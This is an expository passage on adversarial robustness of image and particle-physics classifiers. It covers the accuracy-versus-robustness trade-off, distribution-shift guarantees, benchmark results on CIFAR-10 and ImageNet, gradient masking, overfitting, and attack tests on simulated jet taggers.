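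Choosing a better rule does not remove the conflict between nominal and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the strong feature is 95% reliable and the attack can reverse the weak ones, a rule with nominal error rate δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A rule with 99% nominal accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This is because attacked samples look like rare nominal ones. Suppose a positive sample has a strong feature of +1, and an attack has pushed its weak features to a mean of −0.2. It looks the same as a nominal negative sample whose strong feature is wrong. No rule can tell the two apart, so classifying one correctly means misclassifying the other. Samples whose strong and weak features disagree in this way make up 95% of the attacked data but only 5% of the nominal data, so giving up one point of nominal accuracy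 on them adds 19 points of robust accuracy. In the remaining 5% of attacked samples, the strong feature is wrong too. These look like ordinary samples of the other class, so classifying them correctly sacrifices far more nominal accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained.

Adversarial training leads the model to use only the strong feature. Suppose the loss falls in proportion to the score of the correct class. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.2 to that score on average but lets an attack subtract 0.4, for a net loss of 0.2. The strong feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%, so a unit of weight on it adds 0.9 on average, and a net gain of 0.5 remains after the attack subtracts the same 0.4.

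In mixed training, the attack's effect is multiplied by 1 − α, so a unit of weight on a weak feature has a net value of 0.2 − (1 − α) × 0.4. This value is positive only when α is above 0.5, so under this simplified loss, training keeps the weak features if the mix favours nominal samples and drops them if it favours adversarial ones. Real losses level off as the score rises, which makes this change less sharp.

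Tsipras and colleagues proved a similar result for a standard linear classifier, the soft-margin support vector machine. With 100 weak features whose means are at least 0.4, nominal training gives more than 99% nominal accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives exactly the strong feature's accuracy, with or without an attack.

### The same rules on data from another source

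A new source of data, like an attack, may weaken the strong feature, the weak ones, or both, and each rule's accuracy depends on the features it uses. The table adds a third rule, which combines all the features optimally for nominal data.

| Data | Average of weak features | Strong feature | Best nominal combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw from the same source | 97.7% | 95% | 99.2% |
| Copy attacked with ε = 0.4 | 2.3% | 95% | 9.8% |
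| New source, weak features carry no signal | 50% | 95% | 74.2% |
| New source, strong feature right 70% of the time | 97.7% | 70% | 96.7% |

The robust rule does slightly worse on a new sample from the same source. On data from another source, it can do better by 45 points or worse by almost 28. Its accuracy under attack is the same in both cases, so a physicist or engineer cannot tell from that accuracy alone which to expect.

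A moderate change in the data is enough for the robust rule to do better. If the mean of the weak features falls from 0.2 to about 0.16, their average is no better than the strong feature. The best combination keeps its advantage until the mean falls to about 0.11. In jet tagging, a simulation that slightly exaggerates many faint patterns would favour the robust rule, whereas an error in a single dominant input would favour the nominal rule.

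### When robustness guarantees performance on new data

There is a condition under which robust accuracy does carry over. Suppose every input from the new source has a nominal partner with the same label, and no entry of the two differs by more than ε. Suppose also that the pairing uses each nominal input as often as it occurs in the nominal data. Then, for any model,

average loss on the new data ≤ average adversarial loss on the nominal data

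The proof takes three steps:

1. Let x′ be a new input with label y, and x its nominal partner. Because x′ is within ε of x, it is one of the inputs that an attack on x may choose.
2. The attack chooses the worst of these inputs, so the loss at x′ is no higher than the adversarial loss at x.
3. Averaging over all pairs gives the loss on the new data on one side. On the other, it gives the average adversarial loss, because the pairing uses nominal inputs at their natural frequency.

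If each error counts as a loss of 1, the result also implies that accuracy on the new data is at least as high as robust accuracy on the nominal data.

In the table, the source whose weak features carry no signal meets the condition, because shifting every weak feature by 0.2 against the label produces it, and that is within the budget of 0.4. The strong-feature rule therefore has a guaranteed accuracy of 95%, which matches its actual accuracy. The source with the unreliable strong feature does not meet the condition, because a quarter of its inputs would need that feature shifted by 2, from +1 to −1 or the reverse.

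Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, put this in terms of Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's samples must move to turn it into another. One version, W∞, is the smallest ε for which this can be done without moving any sample more than ε. They proved that the average adversarial loss equals the highest average loss on any source within W∞ distance ε of the original. The guarantee cannot be tightened without knowing more about the new source, because the attacked data are themselves one of the sources it covers.

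The guarantee compares a model's loss on new data with the same model's adversarial loss, so it does not mean that the robust model will beat a nominal one. A nominal model can do much better than its own guarantee, because a model with a poor worst case does badly only if the new data come close to that case. For example, if the weak features' mean falls from 0.2 to 0.17, a model that averages the weak features is guaranteed only 2.3% accuracy but gets 95.5%, slightly above the strong feature's 95%.

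When the measure is accuracy, the guarantee weakens gradually as the shift grows. If a share q of the new inputs has no partner, the model can at worst get all of them wrong, so its error rate is at most its robust error rate plus q. For the source with the unreliable strong feature, q is 25% and the robust error rate is 5%, so the guaranteed accuracy is 70%, again exactly what the strong-feature rule achieves. Cross-entropy has no such limit, because a few very confident errors can make the average loss arbitrarily large.

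Changed labels break the condition even when the inputs stay the same, because partners must share a label. A different mix of classes also breaks it. If half the simulated jets are bottom jets but only 40% of the recorded ones are, at least 10% of the recorded jets have no partner. Pairing jets within each class solves the problem of differing class mixes and gives separate guarantees for signal efficiency and background rejection.

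The proof requires the true worst-case loss, which PGD may not find, so measured robust accuracy may be higher than the real guarantee. The condition is also hard to check from samples. In the 100-feature example, two independent samples of the same class have a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁵ of differing by less than 0.4 in every weak feature. The samples in two test sets from the same source would therefore not pair up within that distance, even though the source has not changed.

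The same problem limits an argument that Staib and Jegelka make about new data. If the training set is within ε₁ of the source distribution, training against a budget of ε₁ + ε₂ protects against attacks of size ε₂ on that distribution. When the data have many input variables, ε₁ alone can be far larger than any useful budget.

### Limits on the average shift

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) limits the average cost of the shifts rather than capping each one. An average limit better describes a source in which most inputs barely change and a few change a lot. In the paper's experiments, the cost of moving an input is the squared distance it moves, and the cost of changing a label is infinite.

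Their attack has no fixed budget. It pays a price γ for each unit of cost and looks for the input with the highest value of

loss at the shifted input − γ × cost of the shift

The proof for paired inputs carries over almost unchanged. The loss at a new input is at most this highest value for its nominal partner, plus γ times the cost of moving between them. If the average cost is at most ρ, averaging over the pairs gives

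average loss on the new data ≤ average highest value + γρ

This holds for every γ, and the best choice of γ makes the bound exact.

Sinha and colleagues turned the bound into a certificate that uses only the training samples. It adds a term for sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. When the loss is smooth in the inputs and γ is large enough, the function the attack maximizes has a single peak, so simple gradient steps find the true worst case.

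The certificate covers only small to moderate shifts. With a small γ, which allows large shifts, the search for the worst perturbation can get stuck, as it can in any other attack. The method also has no guarantee for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose response has a sharp corner. Sinha and colleagues warn that the sampling-error term may be too large for security-critical use, and they left it out of their plots of the certificate. In tests on MNIST, their method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against small attacks but did worse against large ones.

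An attacker has more freedom under a limit on the average shift than under a cap on each shift, because it can leave robust samples unchanged and shift vulnerable ones further. In theory, training against this stronger attacker should also protect against the weaker one. But when Staib and Jegelka tried it on MNIST, ordinary adversarial training with a many-step attack gave the lowest error under a many-step attack. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the best solution, or that the model lost some protection against capped shifts in becoming more resistant to the stronger attacker.

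### How many samples robustness needs

All of these bounds are easier to satisfy with unlimited data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how many samples a robust classifier needs when the data come from two classes with opposite means and every input has independent noise. They chose the noise level so that one training sample is enough for a nominal error rate of at most 1%. The classifier uses that sample, multiplied by its label, as its weights.

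Once ε is above a small threshold, the same kind of classifier needs a number of samples proportional to ε²√d to reach a robust error rate of 1%, where d is the number of input dimensions. No learning method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples, any method's robust error rate is close to 50%. At a fixed ε, increasing d from 100 to 10,000 means the classifier needs about ten times as many samples.

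In the following example, extra samples improve robustness by reducing noise in the weights. A classifier has 10,000 inputs with means of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. Weights copied from one sample are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4.1. On nominal data, the noise nearly cancels out. The score for the correct class, divided by the number of inputs, averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the classifier is almost always right. But an attack with ε = 0.3 can push against every weight, including the noise in it. This lowers the score by 0.3 × 4.1, or about 1.2, and accuracy drops to about 20%. Averaging 25 samples reduces the average size of the weights to 1.17 and the attack's effect to 0.35, so the classifier is almost always right even under attack.

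The lower limit on the number of samples also matters without an attacker, because its proof uses a single fixed shift for each class that does not depend on the trained model. A model trained on too few samples can therefore be vulnerable to a small, constant shift between the old data source and a new one.

The number of samples needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are always +1 or −1, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so it needs no more samples to be robust than nominal training needs.

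With few samples, adversarial training can also harm nominal accuracy, even if the ideal model is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* with a staircase-shaped function. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the nearest whole number. A few samples are enough to fit a straight line to those inputs. Adversarial training also requires the same output slightly to either side of each training input, so the model has to learn the steps. With 40 samples, it gets many steps wrong between and beyond the training inputs, but with 25,000 the samples cover all the steps and the model does better than the straight line.

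The learning problem has a single best solution that training can find, so poor optimization is not the cause. When Raghunathan and colleagues flattened the staircase to a constant, the robust solution was also the simplest, and adversarial training helped at every sample size.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found an exact condition for linear models that fit their training data perfectly with the smallest possible weights. In a special case of their example, the true weights are 1, 0 and some third value. The only nominal training input is (0, 0, 1), which settles the third weight and leaves the other two at 0. An extra input, (1, 1, 0), stands in for the perturbed data. Its correct output is 1, so the smallest first and second weights that fit it are ½ and ½. This moves the first weight closer to its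 true value and the second further from it.

A correctly labelled extra sample can raise a model's error on one data source and lower it on another. When the first input has a mean square of 1 and the second has a mean square of 10, the squared error is 1 for the nominal model and 2.75 for the model trained with the extra sample. On a source where the two mean squares are swapped, the nominal model's error is 10 and the other model's is still 2.75. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that such a sample cannot raise the error on the original source if the training data cover every direction in which the inputs can vary.

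Their remedy is robust self-training. A nominal model labels many unlabelled inputs, and a new model then trains on these and the original samples while also learning to resist perturbations. For linear regression without noise, they proved that this lowers the robust error as far as possible without raising the nominal error. Recorded jets would provide plenty of unlabelled inputs, but the labelled jets are simulated, and the proof does not cover labelled and unlabelled inputs from different sources.

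As training data increase, the harm from adversarial training disappears in the staircase example of Raghunathan and colleagues, but in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training can help at first and hurt later. In the latter model, a learned average of the 100 weak features is right only about 85% of the time with ten training samples and needs about 55 to match the strong feature's 95%. Both groups report image experiments that fit their own theory. Their results differ even on MNIST, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to how the networks were initialized.

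### Whether the trade-off is inherent

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data removes the conflict between nominal and robust accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images differ from this model because their classes are far apart. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031, so perturbing both images cannot make them identical. Classes in the other three image datasets they checked were also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images.

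Yang and colleagues proved that if members of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when inputs are shifted by up to ε. One such classifier picks the class with the member closest to the input. A shifted input is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other class, so the answer does not change. On this view, current training methods cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and Yang and colleagues point to the large gap between the methods' training and test accuracy.

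The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible member of each class, whereas a real model has only a finite sample. Separation in a finite sample is also weak evidence that the classes themselves are separated. In the example with 100 weak features, where the trade-off is certain, two points with different labels have a chance of less than 10⁻³⁸ of being within 0.8 of each other in every feature, so any dataset of realistic size would look perfectly separated at ε = 0.4.

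Human vision also suggests that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since small changes to pixels do not affect what people see. Raghunathan and colleagues use this argument to set aside explanations of the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy that hold even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues question the argument because people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines rely on fragile features that people do not use. If so, a robust model could match human accuracy and still be less accurate than the best nominal model.

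The trade-off could also come from models that are too simple. Nakkiran proved that linear classifiers face such a trade-off and blamed their simplicity, as Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) note in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They instead study a classifier that can draw any boundary between two classes, and compare its boundary with that of the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable class and so has the lowest possible nominal error.

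With unlimited data, the robust boundary is at most a constant times √ε from the Bayes boundary, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, so it approaches the Bayes boundary as the budget ε shrinks. The theorem requires probabilities that change gradually and differ clearly on either side of the boundary. It is consistent with the result of Tsipras and colleagues because their setting has a strong feature that jumps between two values and a budget large enough to reverse the weak features.

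With finite data, the guarantee of Morris and colleagues requires about (1/ε)^(Cd) samples, where d is the number of inputs and C is between 1.5 and 3. For 12 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁸ samples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a jet tagger with 184 inputs.

Other recent theory finds a lasting loss of accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. For any positive perturbation budget, adversarial training lowers their nominal accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case of the data model. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that more data can reduce robustness. In its model, adding hard training samples,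 whose signal is smaller than ε, raises nominal accuracy on hard test samples but lowers robust accuracy on them. As with the weak features, an attack can reverse the signal that the extra samples teach the model to use.

The original explanation is still used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the weak-feature result as an informal theorem, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites it alongside methods that use unlabelled data to improve the trade-off.

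The size of the conflict also depends on how the inputs are encoded. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) points out that a reversible change of the inputs leaves the lowest possible nominal error unchanged, because a classifier can always undo it. The lowest possible robust error can change, because the limit on the attacker's perturbations applies to the new inputs.

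In one example, every input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the class depends only on whether the first input is above ½. An attack with ε = 0.1 succeeds on the 20% of samples closest to the boundary. A second version rearranges the samples so that the class depends on whether the sum of all the inputs is above its midpoint. The best classifier still makes no errors on nominal samples. But with 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour photograph, an attack with the same ε succeeds on at least 99% of samples.

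## Attack tests on image benchmarks

Researchers use the same basic test to measure how much adversarial training lowers nominal accuracy and raises robustness on real photographs, since these effects can't be determined from theory alone. They train a network on one image collection, attack it within a stated perturbation limit on test images from the same collection, and report nominal and robust accuracy.

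Mądry and colleagues set the standard for attack tests in 2017 using CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. Their network's robust accuracy of 45.8% is the baseline for later results, and most CIFAR-10 tests still use their perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, written as ε = 8/255.

### Budgets and attacks

The choice of budget matters a lot. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) tested two CIFAR-10 networks, both ResNet-18, a fairly small design. One was trained on nominal samples and the other against a 10-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255.

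| Test budget ε | Accuracy after nominal training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | not tested | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 12.0% |

The nominal network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one only on unperturbed images. A perturbation of 1/255, far too small to see, lowers its accuracy by 45 points, while the adversarially trained network loses 3.5. The adversarially trained network also keeps some accuracy at budgets larger than the 8/255 it trained on, with no sudden collapse just above that value.

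Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack may still be found. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, reports a CIFAR-10 network with 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that has become the standard.

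AutoAttack runs four attacks without tuning them to the network being tested. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

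Papers often report results for several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, lists nominal accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, 20-step and 100-step PGD, an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is too strong to be useful for comparing nominal models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that it pushes nearly all of them below 10% and uses FGSM and PGD instead. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

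### The leading models

RobustBench, a public leaderboard and library of robust models, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one particular defence. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four of its tracks with nominal models. These were the leaders in July 2026:

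| Images and budget | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap | Best nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 18.3 points | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.4 points | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7 points | 91.00% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.2 points | 99.50% |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but ten times as many classes. In the last row, the limit applies to the L2 norm (Euclidean length) of the whole perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. ImageNet's perturbation budget is half as large, so its smaller gap does not mean it is easier.

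All four leaders date from 2024 and are networks that Amini and colleagues modified after other groups had trained them. The original network for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It has more than 300 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples, most of them images from a generative model, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

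In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) came close to the same robust accuracy with a different design, a vision transformer with 302 million weights trained on the real images and 50 million generated ones. On CIFAR-10, it reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% nominal accuracy. The nominal figure is slightly above the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues got from nominal training in 2017. On CIFAR-100, the transformer reached 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% nominal accuracy. Its nominal accuracy is higher than that of the leaders in the table by about two points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100.

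Robust training may still lower nominal accuracy despite these scores, since a nominal model with the same design and data might score higher. Bunzel compared robust models with published scores for nominal models of exactly the same network design. On average, the robust versions scored 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, 14.0 lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet. The comparison is imperfect because training recipes differed and many of the robust CIFAR models had extra data. When Bunzel also included similar designs, only the CIFAR-100 gap grew, to 17.5 points. At least one match behind that average appears to use a CIFAR-10 nominal score by mistake, so the exact matches are more reliable.

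### Scaling up

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from larger networks and more images. Wu and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results that show the effect of the images on one network of 267 million weights. Its robust accuracy was about 64% with 1 million generated images, 66.1% with 100 million, and 70.7% with 50 million from a better generator.

Their own transformers show the effects of model size and training time. Training time is measured in epochs, each covering as many images as the original training set.

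| Transformer | Epochs | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million weights | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 302 million weights | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| 85 million weights | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| 302 million weights | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Tripling the training time of the smaller network helped slightly more than making it three and a half times as large. Nominal and robust accuracy both rose in every case, which fits the view that too little data causes part of the usual trade-off between them.

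Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, the simplest formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training samples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The loss is the TRADES loss, which combines nominal and adversarial performance. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, so scaling cannot bring the loss below E.

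According to the formulas, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its amount of training. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one point. A larger run then set the record of 73.71%, which Amini and colleagues later raised.

In the long run, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips, whereas the record run used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The forecast is very uncertain because it extends so far beyond the fitted runs, and it covers only WideResNets, one family of networks. The transformer of Wu and colleagues has since done better than the record WideResNet with fewer distinct images of lower quality, so a change of design can improve on the forecast.

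Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether 100% accuracy is a sensible target. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. They judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer fitted its label. Some had become unclear, and others now showed a recognizable object of the wrong class. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

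The two 90% figures may agree partly by coincidence, because the human sample was tiny and the attack targeted the network rather than people. Even so, the invalid images show that perturbations of up to 8/255 can change what some small images depict, and a robust network should not assign the original label to all of those.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the remaining errors. For each class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to that class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated in how many directions the resulting images varied. For a nominal CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer directions, but even the most robust networks had about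 250.

This fits the idea that fragile networks classify a vast range of meaningless images as cats, for example, so some wrong class is always nearby. But part of the correlation may come from the method. The images start as random noise, which varies in every direction, and if a small change is enough to make a network confident, the final images will vary almost as much as the noise.

### Gradient masking

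Some defences raise measured robust accuracy through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to the attack but leaves the harmful inputs in place. The two-input model from earlier sections, with weights 2 and −1, gives a simple example. The nominal input (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.5, and FGSM with ε = 0.2 changes it to (0.1, 0.3), which scores −0.1 and is misclassified.

Multiplying both weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, but the nominal score becomes 500 and the loss about e^(−500). The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds both the loss and its gradient to zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it does not move the input and the model seems perfectly robust. The input (0.1, 0.3) still gets the wrong class, now with a score of −100, and an attack on the score instead of the loss would find it at once. One of AutoAttack's two versions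 of PGD deals with this kind of masking by using a loss that does not change when all scores are multiplied by the same factor.

A simple way to check an attack is to give it an unlimited budget. If it can change every pixel to any value, it can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marked ballots, found that one many-step attack with an unlimited budget still left a network with 16% accuracy. Every many-step attack tested on that type of network had the same problem when the attack used cross-entropy loss. The remedy was to refine the attack, because running several similar gradient attacks would not have helped.

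Attacks that don't use gradients provide a second check for gradient masking. They have less information than PGD and should do worse, so if they do better, the gradients are misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used this test on a range of models and found masking in only one. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found it in two published defences. With more steps and random restarts, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of one of them by about another 9%, but barely changed the accuracy of most of the other defences.

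The current leading methods also mask gradients to some extent. Amini and colleagues take a trained network, compute the mean of each internal feature over the training set, and replace any feature close to its mean with the mean itself. Small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can use them. The replacement also blocks the gradient, because the output no longer responds to small changes in that feature.

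Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two further tests on their ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, the modification raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. They then designed an adaptive attack that avoids targeting blocked features. It lowered the modified network's accuracy from 53.9% to 53.6%, still two points above the original's 51.6%. Most of the gain on this small network therefore appears to be real. They did not repeat the adaptive attack on the record CIFAR-10 network, where the modification added 1.6 points, so the exact order at the top of the leaderboard is less certain than the general level of accuracy there.

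### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a one-step attack can cause the catastrophic overfitting that Wong and Rice identified, in which the network masks its own gradients. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so training never tests smaller shifts. The network can therefore reach a low training loss with a loss surface that is low at the nominal image, high partway to the edge of the budget, and low again where FGSM lands. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the high region in between.

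*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for four one-step methods, averaging three runs of each.

| Training method | Nominal accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.9% | 61.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start | 80.1% | 54.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
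| N-FGSM | 74.7% | 59.8% | 41.7% | 22.5% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 79.8% | 62.1% | 42.4% | 25.9% |

Training with plain FGSM works well at ε = 4/255 and fails completely at 8/255. The failed network has the highest nominal accuracy of the four, so anyone who checked only nominal and FGSM accuracy might well choose it. Wong and Rice's random start prevents the collapse at 8/255 but not at 10/255.

The last two methods are less prone to collapse. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step, which lowers nominal accuracy somewhat. ℓp-FGSM shifts pixels with larger gradients more, without adding noise, so its samples do not all lie at the corners of the budget. Training with many-step PGD also avoids the problem but takes more computation. With any method, a short PGD test on held-out images during training will reveal a collapse.

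### Robust overfitting

In many-step training, overfitting develops more slowly. After a certain point, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall even though the adversarial loss on the training images continues to decrease. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, describe this robust overfitting as a dominant phenomenon. The attack still works properly, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist perturbations of its training images, but this resistance does not fully carry over to new images from the same source.

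Even the best networks show a large difference between training and test images. Amini and colleagues attacked one of the leading CIFAR-10 networks, before any modification, on both sets:

| CIFAR-10 images | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 99.2% | 93.4% |
| Test | 93.3% | 73.9% |

The difference between training and test accuracy is 6 points without an attack and almost 20 with one. These figures come from one fully trained network, so they do not show when during training the difference arose. The network can classify nearly all its training images correctly under attack, so most of its shortfall on attacked test images comes from failing to generalize to new images from the same distribution. This matches the theoretical result of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can need far more samples than nominal accuracy.

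One remedy is to stop training early. A common recipe, which Wu and colleagues describe, sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them after every epoch and keeps the version of the network with the highest accuracy on the attacked images. Amini and colleagues used the test images themselves to choose the best epoch for their ResNet-18, which makes its scores slightly too favourable.

More data is a better remedy than early stopping because it raises the peak accuracy instead of only preserving it. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. Nominal accuracy rose from 77.2% with only real training images to 94.4% with 90% generated images, and robust accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. They did not stop early in any of their runs, and longer training still helped.

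Label smoothing had a smaller effect. It trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full confidence and to spread the rest over the other classes. This raised one transformer's robust accuracy from 70.5% to about 71%.

### Other kinds of perturbation

A network that resists one kind of perturbation may be weak against another. Amini and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with a separate limit on the change to each pixel value, then attacked it with a limit of 0.5 on the total length of the perturbation. Its accuracy under this attack was 60.0%.

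A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If an attack spreads a change with an L2 length of 0.5 evenly over them, each value moves by only about 2.3/255. In the earlier results for this network, accuracy stayed above 73% under such small, even shifts. The attack does more damage because it can concentrate the same length on fewer values. It could move a single value by 128/255, sixteen times the limit used in training.

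*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacked two ImageNet networks that appear to be adversarially trained models from earlier work. The attack could set up to 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a standard-sized image, to any value. Its strongest version reduced the networks' accuracy to 7.4% and 7.8% on 500 images. An established attack of the same kind reduced it to about 11%, so the measured accuracy again depended on how the attack searched for changes. The paper used the same 500 images to choose among versions of its attack, which may make the chosen version look slightly stronger than it is.

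Results are mixed for larger, more natural image changes. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested many image models with random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. None of these attacks involved a search for the worst case within a set limit on the size of the change. Additional adversarial training made the common network ResNet-50 more robust to changes in structure but not to changes in colour. Across models, ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets were more robust than others trained on much more data.

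Colour changes easily exceed the usual perturbation limit. If a camera records a scene 10% brighter, a pixel value of 200 becomes 220. That shift of 20 is above the standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8, so the theoretical guarantee for new data no longer applies, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. An AutoAttack score of 75% means that accuracy is at most 75% when an attacker picks the worst shift of up to 8 for each test image. Accuracy on the brighter photographs could be well above or below that, and only a test on such photographs can measure it.

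## Attack tests on simulated particle collisions

An attack on a photograph counts as small if a person would hardly notice the change. Particle physicists need a different standard, under which a change is small if their usual checks of simulation against recorded data would not detect it. Attack tests on simulated collisions measure how far changes this small can lower a network's performance, and whether adversarial training reduces the loss.

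### The worst-case demon

In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) proposed using attacks to estimate errors that standard checks cannot reveal. They imagined a demon between the collision and the detector that alters each measurement to confuse the network as much as possible without being noticed. No real simulation error would be designed to confuse the network, so if even the demon can do little harm, physicists can safely ignore mismodelling of the kind it imitates.

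The tests used two networks that pick out jets from decaying Z bosons among ordinary quark and gluon jets. One took the momentum and direction of up to 64 pieces of each jet, about 200 numbers, and reached an AUC of 0.88. The other took four standard quantities for each jet, such as its mass, and reached 0.79.

They measured the damage by its effect on the expected significance of a discovery, which is what matters in a search and is roughly the number of signal events divided by the square root of the number of background events. A threshold that keeps 50% of the signal and 4% of the background multiplies the significance by 0.5/√0.04 = 2.5. The 200-number network multiplied it by about 2.5 at its best threshold, and the four-quantity network by about 1.5.

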